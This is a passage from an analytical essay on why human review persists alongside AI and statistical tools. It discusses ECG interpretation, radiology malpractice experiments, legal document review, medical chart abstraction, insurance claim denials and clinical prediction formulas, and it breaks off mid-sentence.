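The largest of these comparisons was between technicians and a program, with cardiologists as judges. Some patients wear a recorder for days or weeks. Technicians then analyse the recording, which can contain up to 100,000 heartbeats a day, and send a report to a physician. In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) ran a program called DeepRhythmAI on 14,606 such recordings, averaging two weeks each, that 167 technicians had already analysed. They asked 17 panels of cardiologists to judge 5,235 sampled stretches.

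The AI missed a critical rhythm disorder in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 for the technicians. The AI's advantage grew with the length of the recording, as one would expect with such repetitive work. Technicians were about 8 times as likely as the AI to miss a diagnosis when the recording lasted a day or two, and 18 times as likely when it lasted eight days or more.

| Rhythm disorder | Caught by AI | Caught by technicians | AI alarms that were real | Technician alarms that were real |
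|---|---|---|---|---|
| All critical disorders | 98.6% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or more | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| Complete heart block | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |

The AI caught nearly all cases of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart and can kill, but almost three in four of its alarms for it were false. Overall, the AI raised a false critical alarm about once in every six recordings, and the technicians once in every 14. That comes to between two and three extra false alarms for each extra diagnosis. The extra alarms seem worth accepting, because a physician can dismiss a false alarm in a moment, whereas a missed diagnosis may never be discovered.

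The panels reviewed only stretches that the AI or the technicians had flagged, so any disorder that both missed went uncounted. Medicalgorithmics, the company that makes DeepRhythmAI, also took part in the study. These limitations weaken the result a little, but neither seems likely to account for a fourteenfold difference. The AI did better than technicians on recordings from ordinary practice, though it read them after the fact and nobody treated patients based on its readings.

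Johnson and colleagues want to remove the technician and keep the physician, who would confirm the episodes that the AI picks out. Earlier networks had matched cardiologists, who are generally better than technicians at reading ECGs, but nobody had yet removed the technician. In an essay on the study, Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues explain this without mentioning law. They say no earlier work had shown how many patients would go undiagnosed if the machine reported directly to the physician.

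### Heart attacks, 2025 and 2026

Doctors' most consequential use of an ECG is deciding whether to rush a patient into surgery to reopen a blocked artery. Queen of Hearts, a program from Powerful Medical, looks for these blockages. The American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025) reports a study of 1,032 patients for whom three hospitals had activated their emergency procedure. Later tests confirmed 601 heart attacks. The program found 553 of them on the first ECG, while standard triage found 427. The false-positive rate was 7.9% for the program and 41.8% for triage.

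The second comparison is unfair to the people, because the study included only patients for whom somebody had raised the alarm. The sample contained people's false alarms but none of the patients they had rightly decided not to send, so the study can't show how often the program would have raised an alarm over those patients. The comparison of heart attacks found is sounder, although it also leaves out any that never triggered the procedure. Mohamad Alkhouli, a Mayo Clinic cardiologist, wrote in an accompanying comment that the program still needed testing on new patients as they arrive.

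A randomised trial in Turkey has done some of that, with 6,000 patients at 18 centres. Powerful Medical (2025) announced that patients in the AI-assisted group got treatment up to five hours sooner and did better in the short term. These were secondary results from the company that sells the program. The doctors in that group used the AI rather than being replaced by it, so the trial provides some evidence about mixed teams but none about whether the doctor was still needed.

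Queen of Hearts also gives a rough measure of how long device approval can delay a machine. Powerful Medical first launched it in November 2023, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AI dramatically improves the detection of severe heart attacks*. The FDA gave it "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up review, in March 2025. Powerful Medical (2026) announced its authorisation in September, nearly three years after the launch. That delay matters for a program that may save lives, but it is short compared with a lag of decades. The authorisation is for detecting heart attacks that need a cardiologist's urgent review, so a cardiologist is still involved.

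Other recent clearances follow the same pattern. In August 2026 the FDA cleared a program from Tempus that looks in standard ECGs for signs of high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Hodson (2026), in *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*, notes that it is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool and that clinicians should interpret its result together with the original ECG, symptoms and other tests. It makes sense to consider other tests, but it is less clear what the doctor's own reading of the ECG adds, since such programs are meant to find patterns that doctors can't see in it.

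### What Medicare pays for

The payment rules are the strongest evidence for this view. CMS's *Electrocardiographic Services* (2004), Medicare's national coverage rule, covers the review and interpretation of ECGs "only by a physician". It also covers computer analysis, but only in the same settings and circumstances as other ECG services. A hospital can therefore use software to read ECGs, but it can be paid for an interpretation only if a physician does one.

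Congress reinforced this in August 1993, when it passed a law requiring Medicare to pay separately for reading an ECG. Medicare had folded that fee into the price of a visit in the early 1990s. If doctors read just as many tracings in the years without a separate fee, the fee is not what keeps them reading. Figures from those years would help test this.

The next argument was over which doctor should be paid. An emergency physician reads the ECG while the patient is on the trolley, and a cardiologist may read it again the next morning. *CMS Final Rule on X-Ray/EKG Interpretations*, reproduced by the American College of Emergency Physicians, sets out the policy for services from January 1996. Medicare normally pays for one interpretation, and if both doctors bill, it pays for the one that contributed to the patient's treatment. It may class the hospital's later "official" reading as quality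 control. But if only one bill arrives, Medicare presumes that the reading was a service to the patient. A cardiologist who reads the tracing after the patient has gone home can therefore still be paid if the emergency physician doesn't bill.

Medicare pays a doctor separately for reading an ECG only if the doctor produces an "interpretation and report". It treats a mere "review" as part of the emergency visit. The manual text in Molina Healthcare's *X-RAYS AND EKGs FURNISHED TO EMERGENCY ROOM PATIENTS* calls for a complete written report like one a specialist would prepare. ACEP warns its members that writing "ECG normal" is not enough. A proper report may give the rate, the rhythm, the main intervals and a comparison with earlier tracings.

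The software prints most of the report before the doctor arrives. Medicare pays for the report, which is much easier to verify than the doctor's attention. The fee for an ECG interpretation is roughly $8, so a doctor who spent 30 seconds on each tracing would earn about $960 an hour. This rewards doctors for quickly approving the software's draft, and it gives nobody in the hospital a reason to ask whether their approval adds anything.

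Medicare has also begun to pay for AI without reducing the physician's payment. The company HeartSciences says hospitals can collect about $136 in 2026 for each outpatient assessment that uses an assistive ECG program, such as one that detects a weakly pumping heart (Hodson, 2026, *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG*). A hospital that can bill for both the program and the physician has no financial reason to choose between them.

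### Who still over-reads

In American hospitals, a cardiologist or another physician usually makes the final reading. In 2007 the American Heart Association and two other cardiology bodies described computer interpretation as an adjunct and recommended that a physician over-read every computer report, with no exception for tracings the software labels normal.

Technicians have less protection, and it varies with the type of monitoring. For recorders worn over a day, Medicare's coverage rule describes a computer analysing the data and a physician interpreting the computer's report, with no technician in between. For round-the-clock telephone monitoring after a heart attack, the same rule requires a technician or other non-physician to be on hand to receive the calls and data, and does not allow a recording device as a substitute.

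Some technicians still do the first kind of work, though they should be disappearing from it if the rules alone kept people in place. The company iRhythm uses an FDA-cleared algorithm with the same record as Hannun's network, including the score of 0.837 that beat the average cardiologist. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* describes a screening trial, run from Oxford, for which iRhythm supplied the ECG analysis. iRhythm's technicians, rather than cardiologists, reviewed and classified the algorithm's findings, and the Oxford team did no over-reading of its own. Medicare's physician rule can't account for that arrangement in a British trial, although iRhythm may have applied the procedure it uses for American customers. Removing false alarms is also a sensible job for a technician, given how many DeepRhythmAI raised.

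The payment argument also fits Britain poorly. Hospital cardiologists in the National Health Service draw a salary and earn nothing extra for each tracing, so an American-style fee can't be what keeps them reading ECGs. Macfarlane and Kennedy, writing from Glasgow, say that cardiologists will always want to make their own interpretations and will often declare the automated one wrong. Professional habit or distrust seems to be part of the reason they keep reading, as the fee is in the United States.

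### Are the programs still too dangerous?

A rival explanation is that doctors review the software's ECG readings because it makes mistakes that could kill someone. This is clearly the better explanation for most of the period since 1957. Programs in the 1970s could give contradictory readings of a single recording, and those in 1991 missed two in five heart attacks on the underside of the heart. Removing the legal requirement then would have been reckless.

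It still has some force. Physicians at Cedars-Sinai changed almost one report in five in 2023, and those changes can't all have been matters of taste. In 2012, four manufacturers ran their programs on the same tracings and got measurements different enough to lead to different interpretations of the same ECG.

Much of this evidence concerns traditional software, and the machines that beat doctors are mostly neural networks. Qayyum and colleagues describe one that covers 38 abnormalities on the standard ECG. It scored better than a widely used commercial system on all but one, but its F1 scores were only about level with those of cardiologists. It is therefore doubtful that a field win has happened at all for the whole task of reading any standard ECG for anything that might be wrong. Doctors were better for most of the 69 years since Pipberger started, which greatly shortens the lag that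 law has to explain.

The risk of error can't explain why the rule covers every ECG, however. If doctors checked ECGs only because of dangerous mistakes, they would concentrate on the kinds of tracing the software reads poorly and let it clear the rest. When DeepRhythmAI reported no critical disorder, it was right 99.9% of the time, against 99.1% for the technicians. A rule based only on safety would presumably be looser for results like these, but Medicare's rule and the 2007 guidance call for a physician every time, whatever the program's record.

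### Machines that already read alone

Regulators allow software to act on an ECG without a doctor. An automated external defibrillator reads a collapsed person's heart rhythm and determines whether to permit a shock. Some smartwatches record a single lead and report whether it shows atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. Macfarlane and Kennedy cite a study of 50 patients in which the watch caught only 41% of cases but raised no false alarms.

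So even though a machine might err, the law is less strict about requiring a person where no doctor was going to read the tracing anyway. The reason could be that doctors are protecting paid work, or it could be common sense, since a mediocre reading is better than none. Both explanations fit the defibrillator and the watch equally well.

Screening for diabetic eye disease is a better test, because a machine can take over work that specialists do get paid for. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. Its main trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. The program caught 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. In 2021 the American billing system added a separate code for retinal images that a machine reads alone, and Medicare set a national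 price for it the following year.

Few clinics took it up, and specialists still did nearly all the diabetic eye exams. Stanford researchers who searched a large database of US insurance claims found only about 15,000 for the new code by June 2023. Even if the database missed nine claims in ten, the total would be 150,000 exams over two and a half years. About 38 million people in the US have diabetes, and most of them should have their eyes checked every year or two.

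This counts against the strong form of the view, that people leave once the rules let them. It is weaker evidence against the claim that rules can keep people in place while they last. A clinic that wanted to use IDx-DR had to buy a camera, train someone to take the photographs and fit the exam into a visit, and the new code paid for none of that in advance. ECG reading doesn't have these obstacles, because the software is already in the machine that records the tracing. If Medicare paid hospitals the same $8 for a normal tracing that the software had cleared alone, they could stop sending those tracings to cardiologists almost at once. The share of hospitals that stopped would show how much of the over-reading had been due to the rule.

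## Chart and document review, and the view that someone must answer for errors

If Medicare paid hospitals for ECGs that software had cleared without a doctor, many hospitals might still want a cardiologist's name on the report. Sooner or later the software would miss a heart attack and the patient's family would sue. Courts, clients and insurers want someone to hold responsible, and nobody can discipline a program or take away its licence. On this view, people keep a task even after the redundancy point, when they no longer improve the result, because others can blame them for errors.

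Medical Brief's *Will AI replace radiologists, or make them even better?* predicts that radiologists will keep double-checking everything an AI reports, in case they have to answer for its mistakes, and that this will use up much of the time AI saves. In the same article, the head of Koios Medical, which sells AI for ultrasound scans, says his company tells radiologists to let the machine look, sign the report and be done with it. Fear of blame could keep radiologists doing the real work of double-checking, or it could leave them with the nominal role of signing.

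### Following a machine and overriding it

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor took less care than a reasonably competent colleague would have, and that this caused the injury. If the doctor followed an AI that was wrong, the two sides will argue over whether a careful doctor would have noticed the error. If the doctor overrode an AI that was right, the patient's lawyer has a written record of a correct warning that the doctor dismissed.

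Ordinary practice largely sets the standard of care, which for now favours keeping people. As long as most radiologists read scans themselves, one who left the reading to software and missed a tumour would struggle to defend that choice. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges that sank in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most tug owners didn't supply them. By the same reasoning, a court could find a doctor negligent for not using a machine that reads scans better than doctors do.

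Experiments with mock jurors suggest that overriding a correct AI increases a radiologist's legal risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people considered two invented lawsuits. In one lawsuit, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Participants blamed the radiologist more when an AI had found the abnormality. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks that missing something an AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. The same team found that jurors were more lenient if they knew the AI's error rates, according to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. That makes sense, because it is easier to excuse a radiologist for dismissing a program that often raises false alarms.

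The team's next experiment varied when the radiologist read a scan. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI flags a brain bleed, the radiologist calls the scan normal, and the patient gets a clot-dissolving drug that makes the bleeding worse. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* explains that nearly 300 mock jurors each heard one of two versions. The radiologist read the scan either only after the AI had flagged it, or both before and after seeing the AI's result. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice.

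The extra reading protected the radiologist but did nothing for the patient. This is good evidence that blame can keep people doing work that doesn't improve the result. Blame can also push radiologists to do less. One who fears being caught disagreeing with an AI can simply agree with it every time, and then contributes only someone to answer for errors. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports one researcher's warning that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests when radiologists agree for this reason.

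The cases were invented, and most real malpractice claims never reach a jury. The jurors also never considered a hospital that had used the AI without a radiologist, so the experiments don't show whether employing one reduces a hospital's own risk.

### Legal document review

In American civil lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents the other side requests, which can mean searching millions of emails. A lawyer must sign the response after a "reasonable inquiry", and a court can treat an incomplete response as a failure to respond. Someone therefore answers for errors, but the federal rules don't require that person to have read every document.

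Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, describe a common assumption among lawyers that the most defensible way to review documents was for a lawyer to examine each one. But this method was not necessarily accurate. In one study they discuss, two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents and agreed on only 28% of those that at least one team called relevant.

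With technology-assisted review, people read only a small part of the collection. As Butler Snow's *2012 a document review odyssey* (2012) explains, a senior lawyer labels a small sample of documents as relevant or not, and software learns from the text how the two groups differ. The software then scores and ranks the remaining documents. In some versions, reviewers work down the ranking and the software learns from each new label. They stop when relevant documents become rare and leave the rest unread.

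Grossman and Cormack compared this with manual review using 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The documents came from a 2009 government-sponsored exercise in which lawyers wrote mock requests and a senior lawyer settled disputes about relevance. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of relevant documents that a review finds. Precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant.

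| Request | Manual reviewers | Recall, manual | Recall, assisted | Precision, manual | Precision, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Law students | 75.6% | 77.8% | 5.0% | 91.2% |
| Deals under one accounting rule | Law students | 79.9% | 67.3% | 26.7% | 88.4% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 25.2% | 86.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Destruction of documents | Professionals | 36.9% | 76.2% | 25.5% | 84.4% |
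| Football and gambling | Professionals | 79.0% | 76.1% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| Average | | 59.3% | 76.7% | 31.7% | 84.7% |

The difference in average recall could be due to chance, but the difference in precision could not. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional manual reviewers had missed, and judged 65% of the misses to be plain mistakes and only 4% debatable. One reviewer, looking for evidence that documents had been destroyed, rejected an email whose writer planned to spend the morning shredding.

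The assisted teams read 1.9% of the documents on average. One team, from the University of Waterloo, spent about 30 hours on each request. Its members averaged 22 seconds per document in their first searches, and at that rate reading the whole collection would have taken over 5,000 hours.

Cormack belonged to the Waterloo team. The paper covers only two of the eleven teams in the exercise, chosen for the paper as the most likely to beat manual review. It therefore shows that good assisted review can win, but is weak evidence about a typical product. The Waterloo team also read every document it handed over, so its result came from people and software working together. The software worked alone only in rejecting documents, but those made up about 98% of the collection.

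Lawyers were slow to use these systems partly because no judge had approved them. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Peck (2012), a magistrate judge at the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, quoted his own earlier remark that many lawyers and their clients seemed to be waiting for a ruling. Peck, who had already commented on a draft of Grossman and Cormack's paper, then accepted computer-assisted review as a way to search for documents "in appropriate cases". A more senior judge upheld his ruling two months later. If lawyers were waiting for a judge's approval when they already had evidence that the software worked, fear of blame was holding them back.

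It is hard to say how much manual review remains. Nextpoint (2026), a company that sells legal software, cites an industry survey in which 66.2% of respondents used language models for document review in real cases. Bloomberg Government's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks* (2026) reports that 64% of company litigation departments use customised generative AI, and that 59% have found it challenging to manage the litigation risks AI brings. These surveys count users of the software, not the documents people still read, so a firm with 50 lawyers on a case could count as a user if one of them tried a chatbot. People are still paid to review documents, so the lag is at least 17 years from the 2009 exercise and has not ended.

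### Extracting facts from medical charts

Hospitals and researchers also pay people, called abstractors, to read patients' charts. Abstractors pull out facts such as the size of a tumour or the date of an operation for research databases, disease registries, billing and reports on the quality of care. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that quality reporting takes a single hospital more than 100,000 hours of work a year and costs it over $5 million.

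Language models do very well on tidy text. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* describes a test on 40 invented cancer letters. A model got 99.5% of the facts right in under four minutes, and a person got 98% right in more than two hours. Real charts are longer and often contain contradictions.

*Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared surgeons who read 1,366 breast cancer records from Korean hospitals with a model that processed 1,734 others. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), three junior doctors and a medical student reviewed some patients' charts by hand and corrected a model's answers for others. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson,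 Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,214 questions about 25 patients from a heart-procedure registry. Two certified abstractors had already answered the same questions.

| Study | Accuracy, person alone | Accuracy, model alone | Human time per patient, by hand | Human time per patient, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 100% | 90.8% | about 45 minutes | about 3 minutes |
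| Neuse and colleagues | 68% | 69% | 9.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Matheson and colleagues | about 98% (agreement between two people) | 89.6% | – | – |

The fourteenfold saving in human time in Korea came partly from collecting less, since the surgeons gathered 89 facts about each patient and the model only 31. Per fact, human time fell from about 30 seconds to 6, a fivefold saving. The model cost only $0.15 a patient, but it failed to combine the records of 47% of the patients who had had more than one operation.

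Neuse and colleagues' study is the most useful for locating the redundancy point because it also measured clinicians and the model together. Clinicians who corrected the model's answers were 89% accurate, about 20 points better than either alone. The model's score comes from a slightly different set of items, so it is not strictly comparable. The model scored 92% on nine of those items and 0% on the other three, so a person who filled in those three would have added a great deal.

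In the heart registry, the models correctly answered 96% of simple questions, such as whether a patient had received a drug, but 62% of questions about when something happened. Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, found the same weakness in the records of 5,939 cancer patients, where the best models got the exact date of diagnosis or treatment right only about 55% of the time. A hospital could cope with this if the models declined the questions they were likely to get wrong and left them to a person. Matheson and colleagues told their models to do so, but the models declined only about 5% of the timing questions, so someone also has to check the answers the models do give.

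The human scores call for some caution because Matheson and three coauthors all work for or advise Carta Healthcare, which ran the study and whose abstractors set the standard against which the models lost. Also, none of these studies used the strongest models of 2026. Blame is not needed to explain why people check this work. A wrong entry in a research database will rarely get anyone sued, and the checking catches real errors. Habit may also contribute. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), clinicians often expected that a person would have to correct the model's errors, and they saw chart review as a core part of research training.

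The University of California, San Diego, used to pay an outside contractor to review charts for a 63-step measure of sepsis care that hospitals report to Medicare. Boussina and colleagues say that an AI system with a human check has replaced the contractor. The hospital has to answer to Medicare for its figures either way, so it could replace the reviewers without changing who was responsible. Medicare asks for only 20 cases a month, but in a trial the researchers had the AI assess every eligible emergency patient. Its verdict matched the experts' in 92% of cases, and three members of the team reviewed each case.

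### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

Health insurers review records to decide whether to pay for treatment, and many must involve a doctor before refusing on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director rejected 60,000 in a month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023).

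Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit by Cigna members alleges that the system picked out treatments that did not match preset criteria, and that doctors then denied them in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna called ProPublica's account "misleading and inflammatory".

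If the figures are right, the doctors' role was almost entirely nominal. The law required a doctor's signature on the denials, but the doctors did almost none of the reviewing. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months.

That trust also doesn't appear to be based on PxDx outperforming human reviewers. It applied preset criteria, and a doctor who opened the file could presumably have found reasons to pay that the criteria missed. A legal requirement for human review can therefore hide a handover to machines that happened too early as easily as it can delay one.

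The signatures have not protected Cigna from blame so far. The members sued the company, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. He relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Cigna may therefore be liable for not supplying the doctor's judgment it promised. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but allowed the members to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Swift's *Cigna can't escape US allegations of illegal AI use* (2025) notes similar cases against UnitedHealthcare and Humana.

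No court has yet decided whether Cigna's process satisfied California's requirement for individual review. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The same filing records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, some of which it selected through technology-assisted review under a protocol both sides accepted. The plaintiffs object to doctors who denied claims without opening the files, but they agreed to let software help sort the evidence once they had negotiated how it would work.

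California has since tightened its law. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves that decision for a physician or another qualified health professional. Software can still approve care alone. That fits the view that someone must answer for errors, since a patient who gets treatment has nobody to blame, and the insurer bears most of the harm from a mistaken approval. But the law sets no minimum time for a review. Arizona passed a law in 2025 that also requires the insurer's medical director to exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. That comes closer to requiring a real review, although a regulator would need to see how long the doctor had the file open to enforce it.

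### When somebody else takes the blame

If people keep doing a task because someone must take the blame for errors, they should start to give it up where a company or hospital accepts the blame for them. The maker of IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist, has accepted liability for the program's errors and carries malpractice insurance. Few clinics adopted the program even so, which suggests that removing the doctor's liability was not enough. The cost of setting it up may be the reason.

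Since 1990 Britain's National Health Service has covered negligence claims against its hospital doctors, so a cardiologist who misreads an ECG doesn't have to pay damages. Cardiologists there have kept reading ECGs, so having to pay damages can't be why they keep the task. They can still lose their licence or reputation, so they still bear some of the blame.

In legal document review, by contrast, liability hasn't changed. A lawyer still signs the response and answers for its mistakes, yet in cases that use assisted review nobody reads most of the documents. Peck's ruling changed what counts as careful work by a lawyer. That seems to matter more than who is liable, and it suggests that the need for someone to blame is a much better explanation for why a person signs the response than for why a person reads the documents.

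Kristina Lång, who led Sweden's mammography trial, has another reason for wanting a radiologist to make the final diagnosis. If an automated program misses a cancer, she says in a Medical Brief article, it will be "very negative for trust in the caregiver". Compensation from an insurer can't make later patients trust the program.

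## Clinical formulas and lifts, and the view that people distrust machines

Lång worries about patients' trust in breast screening. A wider version of this view is that people keep many tasks because doctors, patients or customers would rather not rely on a machine, however good it is. They may be wrong to distrust it, because they underrate the machine or overrate themselves. Or they may reasonably prefer a person, because they have grounds to doubt that the machine will work in their case or because they want something besides accuracy, such as a doctor who will explain the result. Someone who would rather watch two people play chess than two computers isn't making a mistake. Mistaken distrust can fade as people get to know the machine, but a reasonable preference can last as long as somebody is willing to pay for it.

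### Meehl's comparison of experts and formulas

The longest record of experts passing over a better method concerns formulas that a clerk can work out on paper. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each, such as age and type of crime, and counted how many were favourable. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the results. Predictions of parole failure based on the count were right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists did slightly better at predicting success (85% and 80%, against 76%), but they had set aside the cases they found doubtful.

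In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies comparing clinical with statistical prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts mentally. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines them, so the same facts always give the same answer. The rule did at least as well as the experts in all but one study, and Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, say that the exception should have counted as a tie. In one of the most lopsided studies, psychiatrists predicted how well 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment. They were right for roughly 45% of the patients, compared with 81% for a 30-item rating scale.

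William Grove and colleagues later pooled 136 studies and published the full analysis in 2000. In Grove and Meehl's summary, the formula won in 64 studies, the expert won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly level. The smallest gap that counted as a win was about 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies the experts had all the formula's information and more, and the 8 they won had nothing obvious in common. Nearly half the studies were ties, so it is too strong to say that formulas beat experts, but a tie is a reason to use whichever method is cheaper.

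Some of Meehl's evidence also bears on the redundancy point. Fourteen university counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students. When they knew a formula's prediction and could depart from it, their forecasts tended to be less accurate than the formula's, though the difference was of only borderline statistical significance. People were still useful for collecting the facts. In another study, skilled readers of case files rated individual features of each case well enough for a crude formula to predict the outcome from their ratings. When the same readers predicted the outcome themselves, they did no better than chance.

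### A score worked by hand

A clinical formula can need very little arithmetic, as in the appendicitis score that the physician Alfredo Alvarado published in 1986. The right-hand column shows the points for an invented patient.

| Finding | Points if present | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Pain that has moved to the lower right of the abdomen | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of appetite | 1 | 0 |
| Nausea or vomiting | 1 | 1 |
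| Tenderness at the lower right | 2 | 2 |
| Pain when the doctor suddenly releases pressure | 1 | 0 |
| Raised temperature | 1 | 1 |
| High white blood cell count | 2 | 2 |
| High share of one type of white cell (neutrophils) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

A total of 7 or more means appendicitis is probable, 5 or 6 means it is possible, and 4 or less means it is unlikely. This patient should see a surgeon. A doctor still has to press on the abdomen and decide whether it is tender, so the score replaces only the doctor's weighing of the findings.

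Doctors now use dozens of scores like this, nearly always as advice. Guidelines recommend adding up points for stroke risk before prescribing blood thinners to someone with an irregular heartbeat, but the doctor and patient make the decision. Many American judges see a risk score before they set bail and are free to ignore it. Liver transplants are an exception. Since 2002, a formula based mainly on blood tests has ranked American adults on the waiting list by how likely they are to die without a new liver, though a surgeon can still turn down a particular organ. Counted from Meehl's book, the lag for clinical prediction is 72 years so far, and for most decisions it has not ended.

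### De Dombal's program

In 1971 Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his team compared a computer's diagnoses with doctors' for 304 hospital patients with sudden abdominal pain. They entered the doctors' findings into a program that started from how common each disease was and adjusted the odds according to how often patients with that disease had each symptom. The researchers kept its answers from the doctors treating the patients. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. It identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, nine more than the doctors did. Surgeons operated on more than 20 patients who turned out not to need it, and would have operated on only six such patients if they had followed the program.

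Doctors at first accepted the program when they were offered it, which suggests they didn't simply distrust computers. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) tested it in eight British hospitals with 16,737 patients. The accuracy of the first doctor to see each patient rose from 45.6% to 65.3% once the hospitals had the system. Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey afterwards, only four disapproved of it on principle, and nearly all wanted it more widely available.

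Only part of the improvement came from the computer. Doctors who used just the structured form for recording symptoms improved from 45.7% to 56.7%, and those who had both the form and the computer reached 64.8%. The form therefore accounts for 11 of the 19 points gained, so a hospital could get more than half the benefit from the paper form alone.

Seven health districts in north-west England tried the program in 1987, but only two were still using it routinely a year later (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993, *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*). Clyma and Lancaster blamed a lack of support from senior doctors, negative attitudes among junior doctors and too little clerical help. The negative attitudes may have reflected distrust, but almost a third of the doctors surveyed in the earlier trial had complained that the system took too long when they were busy.

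The doctors who stopped using the program may also have been right. Wong, Evans and colleagues (2026) recount in *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* that it did much worse when researchers tried it in Copenhagen. At one Scottish centre it began by outperforming all the doctors, but over 15 years its accuracy fell from 78% to 55%, below the average for resident doctors. Doctors there had good reason to trust it less over time, although one of the original researchers recalls that doctors had stopped entering the obvious cases, which would make the program look worse than it was. But *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (2006) also found that such tools performed considerably better when their own developers tested them. The tools raised fewer false alarms than unaided doctors but may have missed more real cases.

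### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists have run experiments to look for the mistaken kind of distrust. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people play admissions officers at a business school and forecast how well past students had done relative to their classmates. Some participants first saw how well a statistical model's forecasts did for 15 students, some saw how well their own did, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

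People who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat them. This cost them money, because human forecasters made errors 15% to 29% larger than the model's. In a second task, about airline passengers, human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and people who had seen the model still chose it less often. The model that made forecasts about students was off by about 23 percentile places on average, so anyone who watched it saw many mistakes. Seeing human forecasters make larger mistakes did much less to discourage participants from choosing them.

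Aversion of this kind won't necessarily fade with experience, since experience causes it, but it does fade if people get some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), only 32% of participants chose a model whose forecasts they couldn't change. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentile places, 76% chose it, and they moved the forecasts by about 5 places on average. An employer could win staff over to a machine by letting them adjust its output. That would also keep people in the task after the redundancy point, and might make the results slightly worse.

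Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often trust algorithms more than other people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured how far each person moved:

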